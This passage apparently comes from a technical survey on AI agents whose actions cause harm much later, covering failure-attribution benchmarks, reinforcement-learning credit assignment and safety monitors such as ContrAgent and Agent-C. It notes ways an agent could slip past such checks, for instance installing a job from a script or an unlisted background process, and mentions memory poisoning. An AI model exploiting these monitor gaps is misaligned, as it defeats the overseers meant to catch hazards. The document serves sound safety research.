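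Early mistakes were especially hard to find in the Magentic-One runs. The method located 52% of the decisive steps in the last third of a run, 19% of those in the middle third and 8% of those in the first third. Chen and colleagues suggest that bad planning at the start often becomes visible only after later work has failed. Most of the decisive steps in these runs came early, where the method was least accurate.

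The labels themselves are uncertain. Before discussing the cases, TraceElephant's three annotators had an agreement score of 0.72 on which agent was responsible and 0.64 on which step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. They later settled every case, but some answers scored as wrong may match an expert's initial judgment. Agreement may also fall as runs get longer. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), which uses a similar measure, reports 0.91 for customer-service-style tasks averaging 29 steps and 0.67 for programming tasks averaging 120, though the programming tasks may also be harder to judge for other reasons.

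### Failures that surface in a later session

Who&When and TraceElephant cover single runs, each with one task and a known end. At least one benchmark spans several sessions. *MemTrace* (Deng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) collects 160 failures from four systems that give language models a long-term memory. In a typical case, the system stores a user's preference correctly, a later update overwrites it, and much later the system answers a question incorrectly. This is a small-scale example of a latent hazard, where the update is the hazard and the question is the trigger.

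The researchers label the earliest faulty operation whose correction would have produced the right answer, assuming everything after it worked perfectly. They record which operation created, changed or read each piece of memory instead of replaying this ideal run, because a replay would take too many resources and later parts could fail for other reasons.

GPT-5.4 found the faulty operation in 18.75% of cases when it read the whole log. When it could search the recorded operations, it succeeded in 46.25% of cases and used about a quarter as much text. Following the links from one piece of memory to the next had a success rate of 38.13%. For a record that can reach tens of megabytes, a good search tool apparently helps more than reading everything.

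The link-following method begins by looking up old messages that resemble the question and its correct answer. In the deleted-records example, an investigator could search for the names of the lost files. That would find B's move, which triggered the deletion, but not A's job, which specifies only a folder and an age limit. A second search, for the folder, would find the job.

*HoMe* (2026) makes this kind of search easier by saving a copy of an assistant's memory files after every session. Comparing two consecutive copies shows what one session changed. The company could do the same with its list of scheduled jobs.

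*MemSecBench* (2026) deals more directly with harm, because it follows malicious content from an agent's memory to its later consequences and to attempts at repair. In one of its categories, an agent acts on remembered content without checking it enough. The benchmark counts the failure from that action rather than from when the content entered memory, whereas Deng and colleagues' rule would usually point to the earlier operation that stored it. Even benchmarks built for delayed effects therefore have to choose between the hazard, here the stored content, and the trigger, here the action.

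Benchmark failures usually contain a step that is wrong by itself, such as an invented fact or a bad update. In the deleted-records case, A freed the disk space as asked and B's move was routine, but together they caused the harm. A method that looks for mistakes one step at a time could accept both. Wang, Wu and colleagues say they haven't tested whether CHIEF works when a failure builds up from several small deviations.

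A single label is also a poor answer here, even when it is correct, because a method that named only A's installation would be scored as fully correct under the Who&When rule but would miss C's check. A ranked list would be more useful, because an investigator could test each candidate step by replay on a copy of the shared folder. StepFinder ranks the labelled step among its top three in about 60% of the short logs and 30% of the long ones.

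## Carrying a late penalty back to the early action

A log analysis that correctly identifies A's installation helps an engineer with the repair, but A will act the same way next Monday unless someone also changes the model. Reinforcement learning can change it by making penalised actions less likely, but the penalty comes on Thursday night and has to lower the probability of something A did on Monday. *Temporal credit assignment* means working out how much each earlier action contributed to a later reward or penalty, so that learning can adjust the probability of that action. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to a 1961 paper by Marvin Minsky and reports that researchers still lack an agreed mathematical definition of credit.

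### How training scores an action

An agent's *return* from step t is the sum of its rewards from then until the episode ends. A *discount factor* γ, between 0 and 1, usually shrinks the later ones:

G(t) = r(t) + γ r(t+1) + γ² r(t+2) + …

The *value* V(s) of a state is the expected return from that state if the agent carries on as it does now. Q(s, a) is the expected return if the agent first takes action a. The difference between them is the action's *advantage*:

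advantage = Q(s, a) − V(s).

Training makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and actions with a negative one less likely.

Suppose freeing the disk earns A a reward of 1, losing the records brings a penalty of 100, and one nightly job in 50 ever causes such a loss. A installs the job in half of its runs and does a single clean-up in the other half. Without discounting, the job's expected return is 1 − 100/50 = −1, and the clean-up's is 1. Monday's state therefore has a value of 0, the job has an advantage of −1, and the clean-up has an advantage of +1. A training process that had these numbers would soon teach A to choose the single clean-up, but in practice it has to estimate them from runs.

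### Discounts, episode ends and rare losses

With a discount factor of 0.99, a penalty 500 steps later counts for 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 0.7%, of its size, so the job's expected penalty falls from 2 to 0.013. If the job also saved A a little work, worth 0.02, training would favour the job. A factor of 0.999 would preserve 61% of the penalty but also most of the rewards and penalties from hundreds of unrelated steps in between, which makes the estimate noisier.

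If A's episode ends on Monday, its return leaves out the later loss, so both options return exactly 1 whatever the discount factor. The developer could keep a test copy of the server running until Friday, with other agents working on it, and end the episode then. Ending the episode on Monday and adding an estimate of how good the server's final state is would take less compute. If the loss happens in real use, the developer needs Monday's transcript and a provenance label linking the loss to it. The developer may have retrained A by then, so the penalty would be for an older version's action.

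Rarity causes separate problems. If one job in 50 does damage, 500 runs with the job yield about ten examples, though chance could easily make it six or fourteen. A batch of 50 such runs has a 36% chance of showing no loss, which would make the job look harmless.

### Monte Carlo, temporal-difference learning and eligibility traces

A *Monte Carlo* estimate is the average return of all the complete runs in which the agent took the action. It has no *bias*, meaning that it is right on average, but it has high *variance* because individual returns differ widely. In 49 runs out of 50, the job returns 1, and in the other it returns −99. After 500 runs, the estimate still has a standard error of about 0.6, while the true gap between the job and the clean-up is 2. Everything else that affects the reward during the week adds to the variance. To link the penalty to Monday's action, this method needs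 many episodes that last beyond Thursday night.

*Temporal-difference* (TD) learning doesn't need the whole run. After each step, it moves the value of the current state s towards the reward plus the estimated value of the next state s′:

V(s) ← V(s) + α [r + γ V(s′) − V(s)].

The part in brackets is the *TD error*, and α sets the size of the update. The variance is lower because each update includes the randomness of only one step, but the estimate is biased while V(s′) is wrong.

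A late penalty reaches earlier states slowly under this rule. Suppose a chain of states always ends in a loss of 100, with α = 0.1, no discount and all values starting at 0. After the first run, the last state has a value of −10. After the second run, the state before it has a value of −1, and after the third, the state before that has a value of −0.1. In *RUDDER*, Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018) prove that the number of updates needed to correct the bias grows exponentially with the delay.

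TD learning suits latent hazards in one respect, because it assigns values to states. Once the estimator has learned that a server with an unattended deletion job has a low value, the next installation of such a job produces a negative TD error on Monday itself. But this works only if the estimator's input shows the job. If the input contains only A's conversation and the free disk space, the estimator assigns the same value to a server with the job as to one without it.

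*Eligibility traces* speed up the transfer by letting each TD error also update earlier states. A state k steps back gets the error with weight (γλ)ᵏ, where λ is a number from 0 to 1. Setting λ to 0 gives the one-step rule above, and setting it to 1 gives a Monte Carlo estimate. Many language-model developers compute advantages in the same way, by adding up the later TD errors δ:

advantage(t) = δ(t) + γλ δ(t+1) + (γλ)² δ(t+2) + …

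Arjona-Medina and colleagues used λ = 0.9 without discounting in their comparisons. At that setting, an error 44 steps later has a weight of 1%, and an error 500 steps later has practically no weight. For Monday's action to receive half of an error 500 steps later, γλ would have to be about 0.9986. The estimate would then have nearly as much variance as a Monte Carlo estimate.

### Replacing the late penalty with earlier ones

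RUDDER, the method that Arjona-Medina and colleagues introduced, turns one late penalty into several prompt ones. A neural network reads a completed run step by step and predicts the final return after each step. The change in the prediction becomes that step's new reward. With a perfect predictor, the run that loses the records would look like this:

| Event | Predicted return | New reward |
|---|---|---|
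| Start of Monday | 0 | – |
| A installs the job | −1 | −1 |
| B moves the records | −99 | −98 |
| The job deletes the records | −99 | 0 |

If nobody moves any records, the prediction rises from −1 to 1 as the week passes, and the later steps get that gain. The installation gets −1 in both cases. Redistribution turns a rare penalty of 100 into a small, regular one on Monday's action, equal to the job's true advantage. Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove that redistributing the reward this way doesn't change which policy is best, even if the predictor is imperfect.

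The predictor still has to learn from about ten losses in 500 runs that such jobs are dangerous. It can also miss the cause because later states already reveal the outcome. An empty folder on Thursday night is enough to predict −99 without using any information from Monday. Arjona-Medina and colleagues call this *explaining away*. They counter it by giving the network the differences between consecutive steps instead of the full states. On the server, the network would receive the new line in the timetable file on Monday and have to retain it until Thursday.

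One experiment with RUDDER varied the delay. An agent on a 31-by-31 grid starts d squares away from a time bomb, and the episode lasts 1.5d steps. If the agent visits the bomb, it has a 50% chance of receiving a reward of 1,000 at the end of the episode. Each move towards the bomb brings a small immediate penalty, and each move away brings a small reward. In 100 trials at each delay, RUDDER learned significantly faster than Monte Carlo estimation, tree search and TD learning with traces. Its advantage over TD learning with traces grew exponentially with d.

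In another task, which is more like A's situation, only the first two moves matter. The best pair gives a reward of -50 immediately and 150 at step 20, while any other pair gives 50 immediately. RUDDER again learned much faster, although the delay was only 18 steps. The results were closer on 52 Atari games, where adding RUDDER to a standard training method gave higher final scores in 29 games and lower ones in 23. The gains were clearest in games with long delays. Arjona-Medina and colleagues acknowledge that their type of network has trouble with very long sequences and that redistribution can create misleading rewards.

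Lin, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward*, cut each run at a random point and train a network to score each part so that the two scores add up to the final reward. A step's reward is how much it changes the score of the run so far. If the cut falls on Wednesday, A's installation is in the first part and B's move is in the second. The loss requires both actions, but no two separate scores can add up to −100 when both occur and 0 otherwise. The method can represent the loss only if the record of the second part shows that the job exists, and it may then assign all the blame to that part.

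### Reasoning back from the outcome

*Hindsight credit assignment* compares how likely an action was in runs with a given outcome and how likely it was in general:

ratio = P(action | state, outcome) / P(action | state).

A installs the job in half of its runs overall, but in every run that ends with lost records, so the ratio is 1/0.5 = 2. If A lists the folder's contents in every run, that command has a ratio of 1 and gets no blame, even if A issues it just before the loss.

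To carry the penalty back to Monday's action, the method needs a good estimate of the upper probability, and the ten losses are again the only direct evidence. According to *GraphHCA* (2026), the original version trained an extra model to supply this estimate. HCAPO, from *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), instead runs the language model again with the outcome added to its input. This could help with rare harms, because a capable model has already learned that deletion jobs can destroy files. The paper acknowledges that small models may assign credit imprecisely and that adding the outcome makes the input differ from the agent's usual input.

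Zhang points out that knowing the outcome isn't enough to separate luck from causal contribution. As with text logs, hidden state can make a harmless job look like the cause of the harm.

### One score for the whole run

Developers often train language models with *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which needs no value estimator. The model attempts the same task several times, and each run's advantage is its return minus the group's average:

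advantage of run i = R(i) − average of R over the group.

Every token in the run gets this same advantage. Zhang's survey of 69 papers up to July 2026 treats this as the main weakness that newer methods try to fix. A run of 10 to 100 turns can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, and a bad choice at turn 3 gets the same advantage as dozens of good actions after it.

Suppose A attempts the disk task in eight copies of the server and each episode lasts until Friday. Four runs install the job, and one of these loses the records. Seven runs return 1 and one returns −99, so the average is −11.5. Subtracting this average from each return gives −87.5 for every token in the losing run, including the harmless command that checked the free space. The tokens in the other seven runs each get +12.5, including those in the three commands that installed a job and happened to do no damage.

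If half of the runs install the job and one job in 50 does damage, only about 8% of groups of eight would include a loss. In the other groups, all returns are equal, so A learns nothing about the hazard.

GRPO usually also divides by the standard deviation of the group's returns. For seven equal returns and one lower one, this gives about +0.38 and −2.65, whatever the size of the difference. Losing one file would then count as much as losing the whole customer database. Leaving out the division preserves differences in the severity of harm.

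### Comparing actions taken from the same state

*Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (Feng, Xue and colleagues, 2025) introduces GiGPO, a finer-grained method that builds on GRPO.

1. The agent attempts a task eight times from the same starting state.
2. Each run gets an overall advantage, as in GRPO.
3. The program finds states that occur more than once, in different runs or within a single run, and collects the actions the agent took from each.
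4. Each of these actions gets the discounted return from that point on, minus the average for its state.
5. The action's final advantage is the sum of the advantages from steps 2 and 4.

Feng and colleagues illustrate this with a page of search results in an online shop. In one run, the agent clicks the second item by mistake, goes back, clicks the first item and succeeds. In another, it clicks "next page" from the same results and fails. With an assumed discount of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for the purchase, the returns are 0.9³ = 0.729 for the second item, 0.9 for the first and 0 for "next page". Subtracting their average, 0.543, gives advantages of +0.186, +0.357 and −0.543. This ranks the actions sensibly, but the wrong click still gets positive credit because the agent recovered from it.

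They tested GiGPO on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household tasks with up to 50 steps, and on WebShop, a simulated shop with 1.1 million products. The table gives the percentage of tasks completed, averaged over three training runs, for models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters. The version of GiGPO in the table doesn't divide by the standard deviation.

| Method | ALFWorld, 1.5B | WebShop, 1.5B | ALFWorld, 7B | WebShop, 7B |
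|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 72.8 | 56.8 | 77.6 | 66.1 |
| GiGPO | 86.1 | 67.4 | 90.2 | 75.2 |

GiGPO's extra calculations took about half a second per training round, compared with 363 seconds for the rest of the round. In ALFWorld, more than 65% of the states recurred. When no state recurs, GiGPO gives the same result as GRPO.

On the server, all eight runs start from Monday's state, so GiGPO could compare the nightly job directly with the single clean-up. It would still need episodes that last until the loss, a discount factor close to 1, and a loss in at least one run in the group.

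Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *PGPO*, found that when success earns 1 and failure earns 0, this method gives equal credit to all actions taken from the same state in failed runs, even if some were good and others bad. PGPO therefore also scores an action by the state it leads to. It gives each state a *potential*, the average return of all visits to that state, and credits an action with the potential of the next state minus that of the current one.

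In the group of eight, the state "server with a nightly job" would have a potential of (1 + 1 + 1 − 99)/4 = −24, and "server without a job" would have 1. The starting state has −11.5. All four installations would get −12.5, including the three that did no damage, and all four clean-ups would get +12.5. PGPO then rescales these scores within each state. Giving the four installations the same score is the right way to treat a latent hazard, because A did the same thing in all four runs.

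Two details of PGPO would undo this benefit. First, it identifies a state by the exact text of the agent's current observation. If A sees only "disk 40% full" after either action, PGPO treats the resulting states as the same and gives both actions a score of 0. Second, PGPO reduces the weight of these scores on tasks that usually succeed. With its standard setting, the weight is the square of the failure rate, here (1/8)², or about 1.6%. This weighting makes sense for improving task success, but it almost removes the signal when harm is rare.

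On WebShop, the smaller model's success rate was 75.0% with PGPO, compared with 66.5% with GiGPO. On unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, the larger model did slightly worse with PGPO, at 90.8% compared with 92.2%.

*Memory-R2* (2026) comes closest to a persistent environment. It trains agents that build up a memory over several sessions. By a later session, different runs have different memories, so a worse result may come from an earlier session rather than the current one. Training therefore re-runs sessions from a shared memory state for a fair comparison, and also scores the whole sequence of sessions. On the server, the re-runs would compare B's possible moves on copies that all contain A's job, while any penalty for A's installing the job would come from the score for the whole sequence. The tests used questions about long conversations.

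### Critics with extra information and imagined alternatives

Zhang's survey also covers methods that train a *critic*, a separate model that scores each turn. AgentPRM trains its critic with TD learning and traces, because re-running the environment from every turn would take too much compute. It reports needing about an eighth as much data as the Monte Carlo alternative. SWEET-RL gives its critic information that the agent doesn't have, such as the correct answer and the rest of the run. This is promising for delayed harms because the critic could use the full list of scheduled jobs and Thursday's log to score what A did on Monday. A would still learn to act on what it can observe at the time.

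Other methods estimate what would have happened without a turn. C3 defines the credit of turn t as

credit(t) = R(actual run) − estimated R(run with turn t replaced by a default).

The estimate usually comes from a language model, so it is weaker evidence than replay from a restored state. CCPO treats each turn as an intervention in a structural causal model. Its formal results hold only if the assumed causal model is right and no hidden factor affects both the action and the outcome.

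### When another agent sets off the harm

If A, B and several other agents train together, the simplest approach is to give them all the same penalty. An agent that only answered emails that week would then get −100 too, and A's score would depend on what everyone else did. These effects average out over enough runs, but ten losses are too few. A *counterfactual baseline* removes much of this noise by subtracting what the team would have received if only one agent had acted differently.

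The oldest version is the *difference reward*. As *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, it is the team's reward minus the reward the team would have received without that agent. With a default action in place of the agent's absence, this becomes

D(i) = R(actions of all agents) − R(same actions, but agent i takes its default).

If we count only the loss, A's difference reward is −100 − 0 = −100 when its default is a single clean-up. B also gets −100 if its default is another folder, and the email agent gets −100 − (−100) = 0. The difference reward has the same weakness as the but-for test. If D had installed an identical job, A and D would both get 0. The difference reward also needs a separate simulation for each agent, as *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients* (2017) notes.

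That paper's method, COMA, avoids the simulations by training one central critic that estimates Q for every combination of actions. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) gives the formula for agent n's advantage, which in slightly simpler notation is

advantage(n) = Q(s, a) − Σ over a′ of π(a′ | o) × Q(s, a with agent n's action replaced by a′).

Here a is the joint action of all agents, o is what agent n observes, and π is the probability that agent n would choose a′. The sum is the baseline, and subtracting it doesn't bias training because it doesn't depend on the action agent n actually took.

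Suppose that on Thursday the job is in place and B chooses the shared folder 90% of the time. The critic assigns −100 to that folder and 0 to any other, so B's baseline is −90 and the move has an advantage of −10. On Monday, the critic should assign −2 to A's job (a 1 in 50 chance of losing 100) and 0 to the clean-up. A's baseline is −1, so the job has an advantage of −1.

Monday's result holds only if the critic has already learned the −2. COMA's baseline compares one agent's alternative actions at one moment, so the critic still has to carry the penalty back from Thursday by TD learning, with the same difficulties as before. *Addressing Exogenous Variability in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a variant that weights the direct change an agent makes by its influence on the later response. This fits a latent hazard better in principle, since A's direct change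 to the server was harmless until B acted.

Among the multi-agent methods for language models in Zhang's survey, SHARP uses sampled Shapley shares, and M-GRPO compares the results of different teams. Dr. MAS adjusts each agent's advantages using that agent's own reward statistics, because an average shared across agents made training unstable. Using a central critic or changing the team requires access to every agent during training. If B comes from another supplier, A's developer can only treat B as part of the environment and hope that the training runs include enough agents that move old files.

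### Tests on task success and tests on harm

The evidence for all these methods comes from tasks that an agent can complete or fail. The benchmarks in Zhang's inventory cover mathematics, programming, web search, shopping and household tasks. None of those it names tests for harm, although several entries say only "agentic tasks". Even in RUDDER's bomb task, the late event is a bonus for visiting the bomb rather than a penalty. Zhang also observes that most evaluations involve 5 to 30 turns, far short of 500 steps.

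Results on task success in ALFWorld and WebShop may not carry over to rare harms, because trained agents there succeed in most runs but fail often enough that most groups contain both outcomes. More precise credit can also make a harm more likely if the reward leaves it out. If a nightly job frees the disk in fewer steps than a careful clean-up, GiGPO's discounted return is higher for the job, and A learns to install it sooner than it would under GRPO. Zheng, Sun and colleagues likewise warn that better training of this kind may make agents more capable of unsafe sequences of actions.

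The same limit applies to scores taken from a model that has already been trained. *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training* (Oh, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides an action's probability under the trained model by its probability under the model from before reinforcement learning. Under the paper's assumptions, the logarithm of that ratio, multiplied by a constant, equals the action's advantage. Nobody has to repeat an action to score it, which is useful when the action can't be undone, such as deleting a file. The paper uses the scores to choose the best of several runs, predict failure and find faulty steps in the Who&When logs. But the scores reflect only what the training rewarded. If A's episodes always ended on Monday, its training never penalised a lost record, and the installation could score well even in the run that destroyed the records.

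## Writing safety requirements for harms that arrive late

Every training method in the previous section assumes that the penalty has already been defined. Someone still has to decide what the agent must not do and when to penalise it. In the deleted-records example, a developer could penalise A when the customer records disappear on Thursday, or when A leaves the nightly job behind on Monday.

### Penalising the harm or the hazard

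Under a *harm penalty*, A loses 100 points if its job destroys the records and nothing otherwise. Under a *hazard penalty*, A loses points on Monday for every job it leaves behind. If one job in 50 ever destroys the records, the hazard penalty should be 0.02 × 100 = 2 points. Both penalties then average 2 points per job, so a perfect learner would behave the same under either.

The hazard penalty is much easier to learn from because it arrives in the same step as the installation and is the same in every run.

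However, the developer has to know that the risk is 2%. Suppose A loses 2 for every job, and so installs one whenever it is worth over 2 more than a single clean-up. The table compares a job worth 1 more than a clean-up with a job worth 5 more, for three possible values of the true risk.

| True chance of a loss | Correct penalty | Job worth 1 more | Job worth 5 more |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | A declines; the company misses a gain of 0.9 | A installs; the company gains 4.9 |
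| 2% | 2 | A declines; the company avoids a net loss of 1 | A installs; the company gains 3 |
| 10% | 10 | A declines; the company avoids a net loss of 9 | A installs; the company loses 5 |

All gains and losses are averages. Overestimating the risk makes A too cautious about small improvements, and underestimating it makes A install jobs that do more harm than good.

Trial runs give only a rough estimate of the risk. Ten losses in 500 runs are compatible with a true risk of about 1% to 3.6% (a 95% interval), so the correct penalty could be anywhere from about 1 to 3.6. With one loss in 50 runs, the interval is 0.05% to 10.6%. The risk also depends on what other agents do. If the company starts telling its agents to archive old records in shared folders, the 2% might become 20%, but a fixed Monday penalty would stay the same.

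A developer who can wait for the outcome can correct the guess, much as RUDDER does, by cancelling the penalty of 2 if the job ends without a loss and adding 98 more if the records disappear. A wrong guess then affects only the timing of the penalty. Applying the full penalty both when the guess is made and when the outcome is known would double the average penalty per job from 2 to 4.

A hazard penalty also needs a definition of the hazard. If every scheduled job receives a penalty of 2, A has no reason to prefer a far safer job that first moves old files to a holding area for a month. A might also learn to start an endless background script, which does the same thing without appearing in the list of scheduled jobs.

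### Limits on average cost

Pricing a lost database in the same units as free disk space is awkward. A *constrained Markov decision process* avoids this by keeping the two apart. It adds a cost for each state and an upper limit on total cost to the usual states, actions and rewards. In the notation of Jiang, Mai and colleagues (2023), in *Solving Richly Constrained Reinforcement Learning through State Augmentation and Reward Penalties*, the agent should

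maximise E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ)] subject to E[Σ d(sₜ)] ≤ c_max,

where d is the cost and E is the average over all the runs that the agent's policy produces.

Suppose the company limits the expected number of record losses to 0.01 per run, or one per 100 runs. If each job has a 2% risk of losing the records, A may install the job in up to half of its runs. Now suppose A installs it in 700 of 1,000 runs, and 14 of these end in a loss. That is four more than the limit allows, but nothing distinguishes four of the losses from the other ten, and all 700 installations carried the same risk. The limit applies to the policy as a whole, so no particular action broke it, and an investigator can't use it to say which installation was wrong.

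A common way to train under such a limit is to subtract a penalty from the reward for each loss and adjust the penalty during training. The penalty rises while average losses are above the limit and falls while they are below it. If a nightly job is worth 0.5 more than a clean-up, the penalty settles near 25, where a 2% risk of a loss lowers the expected reward by 0.5. The developer no longer has to choose the penalty, but training adjusts it only in response to losses that have already happened, and these are rare.

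Jiang and colleagues discuss three alternatives to a limit on the average. A *worst-case* limit applies to every run. A *chance* limit allows at most a given share of runs to exceed c_max. The third limits the average amount by which runs exceed c_max. A worst-case limit of zero losses would forbid A's job and almost anything else A could do on a live server, because the risk isn't zero.

To handle all of these in one framework, Jiang and colleagues add the cost incurred so far, c, to the state s. The agent then observes (s, c) instead of s, and c grows by d(s) at each step. If a run's total cost D exceeds the limit, they subtract λ × D from its return, where λ is a number the developer chooses. Other runs keep their ordinary return.

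They also prove how large λ must be. For a chance limit with risk level α, it is enough that

λ ≥ (best return ignoring costs − best return under the worst-case limit) / (α × c_max).

Suppose the company tolerates ten lost files a week and wants at most 1% of runs to exceed that. If ignoring lost files would raise A's return from 1 to 1.5, λ must be at least 0.5 / (0.01 × 10) = 5. A run that loses 11 files then incurs a penalty of 55 points. With a 2% chance of such a run, the job's average penalty is 1.1, which exceeds the 0.5 it adds to the return, so A never installs it. A could have installed the job in half of the runs and stayed within the 1% limit, so the guarantee makes A more cautious than the company asked for.

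The running total suits harms that build up gradually, because an agent that has already lost eight of its ten files can respond by taking more care. But on Monday the total is zero whether or not A has installed the job. To make it rise on Monday, the company would have to count unattended jobs instead of lost files, which again means penalising the hazard.

Some rules explicitly link an early action to a later one. Dong, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *From Text to Trajectory*, train agents on rules written in ordinary English, such as "Don't touch lava after you touch grass." Stepping on the grass is harmless by itself, like installing the job, and the agent incurs a cost only when it later touches the lava. Their system compares an encoding of the run with an encoding of the rule to predict whether the run broke it. A second component divides the cost among the steps before the violation,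 in proportion to how relevant each seems to the rule. In navigation and grid tasks, agents trained this way had violation rates up to four times lower than agents trained with the true cost function, probably because the true cost function assigned no cost until the violation itself.

### Learning the cost from safe and unsafe labels

Often nobody can write down the cost function, but a reviewer can still judge whether a whole run was acceptable. TraCeS, which Low, Gong and Kumar (2026), in *TraCeS*, developed for this situation, learns a cost for every step from such labels. A neural network reads the run and gives each step a factor p between 0 and 1. The predicted probability that the run is acceptable is the product of the factors:

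P(acceptable) = p₀ × p₁ × … × p_T.

With a label ψ of 1 for an acceptable run and 0 for an unacceptable one, training minimises the average of

−[ψ log P + (1 − ψ) log(1 − P)].

A factor near 1 means that the step added little evidence of a violation, and a factor near 0 means that it made a violation almost certain. Each step's cost is −log p, so the costs add up over the run. The agent then maximises its reward subject to

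E[Σ −log pₜ] ≤ −log d,

where d is the share of runs that must be acceptable. Because the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average, meeting this condition is enough to reach the target d if the predictions are accurate.

Suppose the network sees only A's own actions, and a reviewer labels each run on Friday. About 2% of the runs with a nightly job end badly, so installing the job should get a factor of 0.98 and the correct hazard penalty, 0.020, without anyone having to supply it. With d = 0.9, the setting in most of the experiments, the limit is 0.105 and A may install the job in every run, since a 2% failure rate is well within the 10% allowed. With d = 0.99, the limit is 0.010 and A may install the job in about half of its runs.

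The result changes if the network's input also includes B's actions. Moving records into a folder with a deletion job predicts the loss almost perfectly, so the network attributes nearly all of the harm to B's move and almost none to A's installation. Labeling during the run also leaves A's installation with almost none of the harm. If a reviewer labels the run on Monday evening, the correct label is "not yet violated", which teaches the network that installing the job was harmless.

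Most of the experiments used such intermediate labels. Low and colleagues tested TraCeS on 12 simulated robot tasks lasting 100 to 1,000 steps, with a label every 5 or 20 steps. A hidden rule made a run unacceptable if its total cost exceeded 25. TraCeS kept the average cost within 25 on all 12 tasks, while a simpler method with the same information did so on five. A standard method that knew the true cost and the limit succeeded on only seven, mostly because its average cost hovered around the limit.

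Low and colleagues tested four tasks with only one label at the end of each run, and kept the average cost within the limit on two. The average cost was 26.6 on the third task and 50.8 on the fourth, a simulated running animal called HalfCheetah. When labels came every 20 steps, the HalfCheetah figure was 22.4. Delayed harms are closer to the harder setting with one label per run, because if Monday's run causes harm that appears on Thursday, nobody can label the run correctly before then.

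The learned costs also tended to peak near when the total crossed 25. That peak locates the violation, but under the hidden rule every earlier costly step counted just as much as the one that pushed the total past 25. On the server, a similar peak would point to the trigger.

Mislabeling is a particular problem when harm is rare. If 20 runs in 1,000 end in a loss and reviewers mislabel 5% of all runs, they will mark about 19 harmful runs and 49 harmless ones as unacceptable. Low and colleagues describe TraCeS as robust to moderate label errors, and on three of four tasks it stayed within the limit when up to 10% of labels were wrong. On the fourth, an error rate of 5% raised the average cost from 18.0 to 33.9.

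TraCeS also assumes that a violation is permanent. This assumption holds when the only copy of a record is lost, but not when someone later restores a lost record from a backup.

### Duties that fall due before the session ends

If the company knows what A should do about a scheduled job, it can state this as a rule instead of learning a cost. *Linear temporal logic on finite traces* is a formal language for rules about the order of events in a run that ends. It extends ordinary logic with operators including G (always), F (eventually) and X (at the next step). The duty to remove a job after installing it is

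G(install → F remove),

meaning that at every point in the run, if A installs a job, A removes a job then or later.

This formula is too weak if A installs several jobs, because a single removal at the end would satisfy it. The company could write one formula for each job name, or keep a count of A's jobs that are still installed and require

G F (open jobs = 0).

In a finite run, this holds exactly when the count is zero at the last step. The count must include only A's own jobs, or A could satisfy the rule by deleting somebody else's.

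ContrAgent, the system that Xiao, Liu and Nuzzo (2026), in *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts*, built, checks such rules against an agent's tool calls. It can translate each formula into a *finite automaton*, a small machine that moves between a fixed number of states as it reads events. The removal rule needs only two states. For a session in which A forgets the duty, the monitor would record:

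| Event | State of the duty | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A checks the free space | Nothing owed | Active |
| A installs the job | Removal owed | Active |
| A lists the folder | Removal owed | Active |
| The session ends | Removal owed | Fail |

The verdict stays "active" after the installation because A could still remove the job, so the monitor can't block the installation as a violation. ContrAgent instead reminds the agent of any unfulfilled duty at the end of the session, and records a failure if the agent still doesn't act. A stricter rule, G(install → X set expiry date), requires A to set an expiry date as its next action, and the monitor rejects anything else A tries first.

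The check doesn't use the language model, so the same recorded session always gets the same verdict. In practice, ContrAgent keeps the part of the formula that remains to be satisfied, instead of building the whole automaton. It updates that part after each event, so a long session doesn't make each check slower.

A contract in ContrAgent consists of an *assumption* about the environment and a *guarantee* that the agent must keep while the assumption holds. Xiao and colleagues count other agents' actions as part of the environment. If A's supplier includes the assumption that nobody moves needed files into the shared folder, B's move breaks that assumption and A's contract no longer applies, even if A left its job running. The report would then attribute the harm to the environment. The company should therefore write these assumptions itself, or at least read them closely.

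On SOPBench, a set of customer-service tasks with written procedures, an unsupervised model completed 91% of the permitted tasks and correctly stopped on 32% of the forbidden ones. With ContrAgent, the figures were 90% and 98%. Putting the procedure in the prompt also prevented most forbidden actions (94%), but the model then completed only 64% of the permitted tasks. These results mainly concern conditions that must hold before an action, so they provide little evidence about duties that must be carried out later.

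Conditions of that kind can still prevent a latent hazard. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, which checks ordering rules while the model is writing a tool call and makes it write a different one if the call would break a rule. In tests on retail and airline tasks, Agent-C raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's compliance from 77.4% to 100%, and the share of tasks it completed while following the policy from 71.8% to 75.2%. On the server, a rule that A may install a job only after C has approved it would block the installation on Monday because C's check was missing.

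A session-end duty is too strict if someone asked for a nightly job, because removing it would undo the work. A deadline such as 30 days is more practical, but the monitor then has to outlast A's session. With the 2% daily chance of a trigger assumed in the first section, about 45% of jobs would still cause a loss within 30 days, and about 13% within a week. A weekly deadline is safer, but someone has to renew every useful job each week.

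Monitors must also recognise the relevant action. ContrAgent looks for specified tools and patterns in their arguments, so it could miss a job that A installs from inside a script. Hand-written rules also become outdated. *AutoSpec* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) updates such rules automatically from runs that people have labelled safe or unsafe. On 291 runs, the revised rules scored 0.98 for code execution and 0.93 for household robots on a measure that combines missed hazards and false alarms, where 1 is perfect. However, each rule applies to a single event. One example rule blocks destructive file operations except on temporary files. The shared folder contained only temporary files on Monday, so such a rule could have allowed A's job.

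### Penalties for side effects

A developer can't list every hazard in advance. From about 2018, researchers therefore looked for a general penalty on unnecessary changes to the environment. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, write the agent's reward as

r(s, a) − β × d(current state; baseline state),

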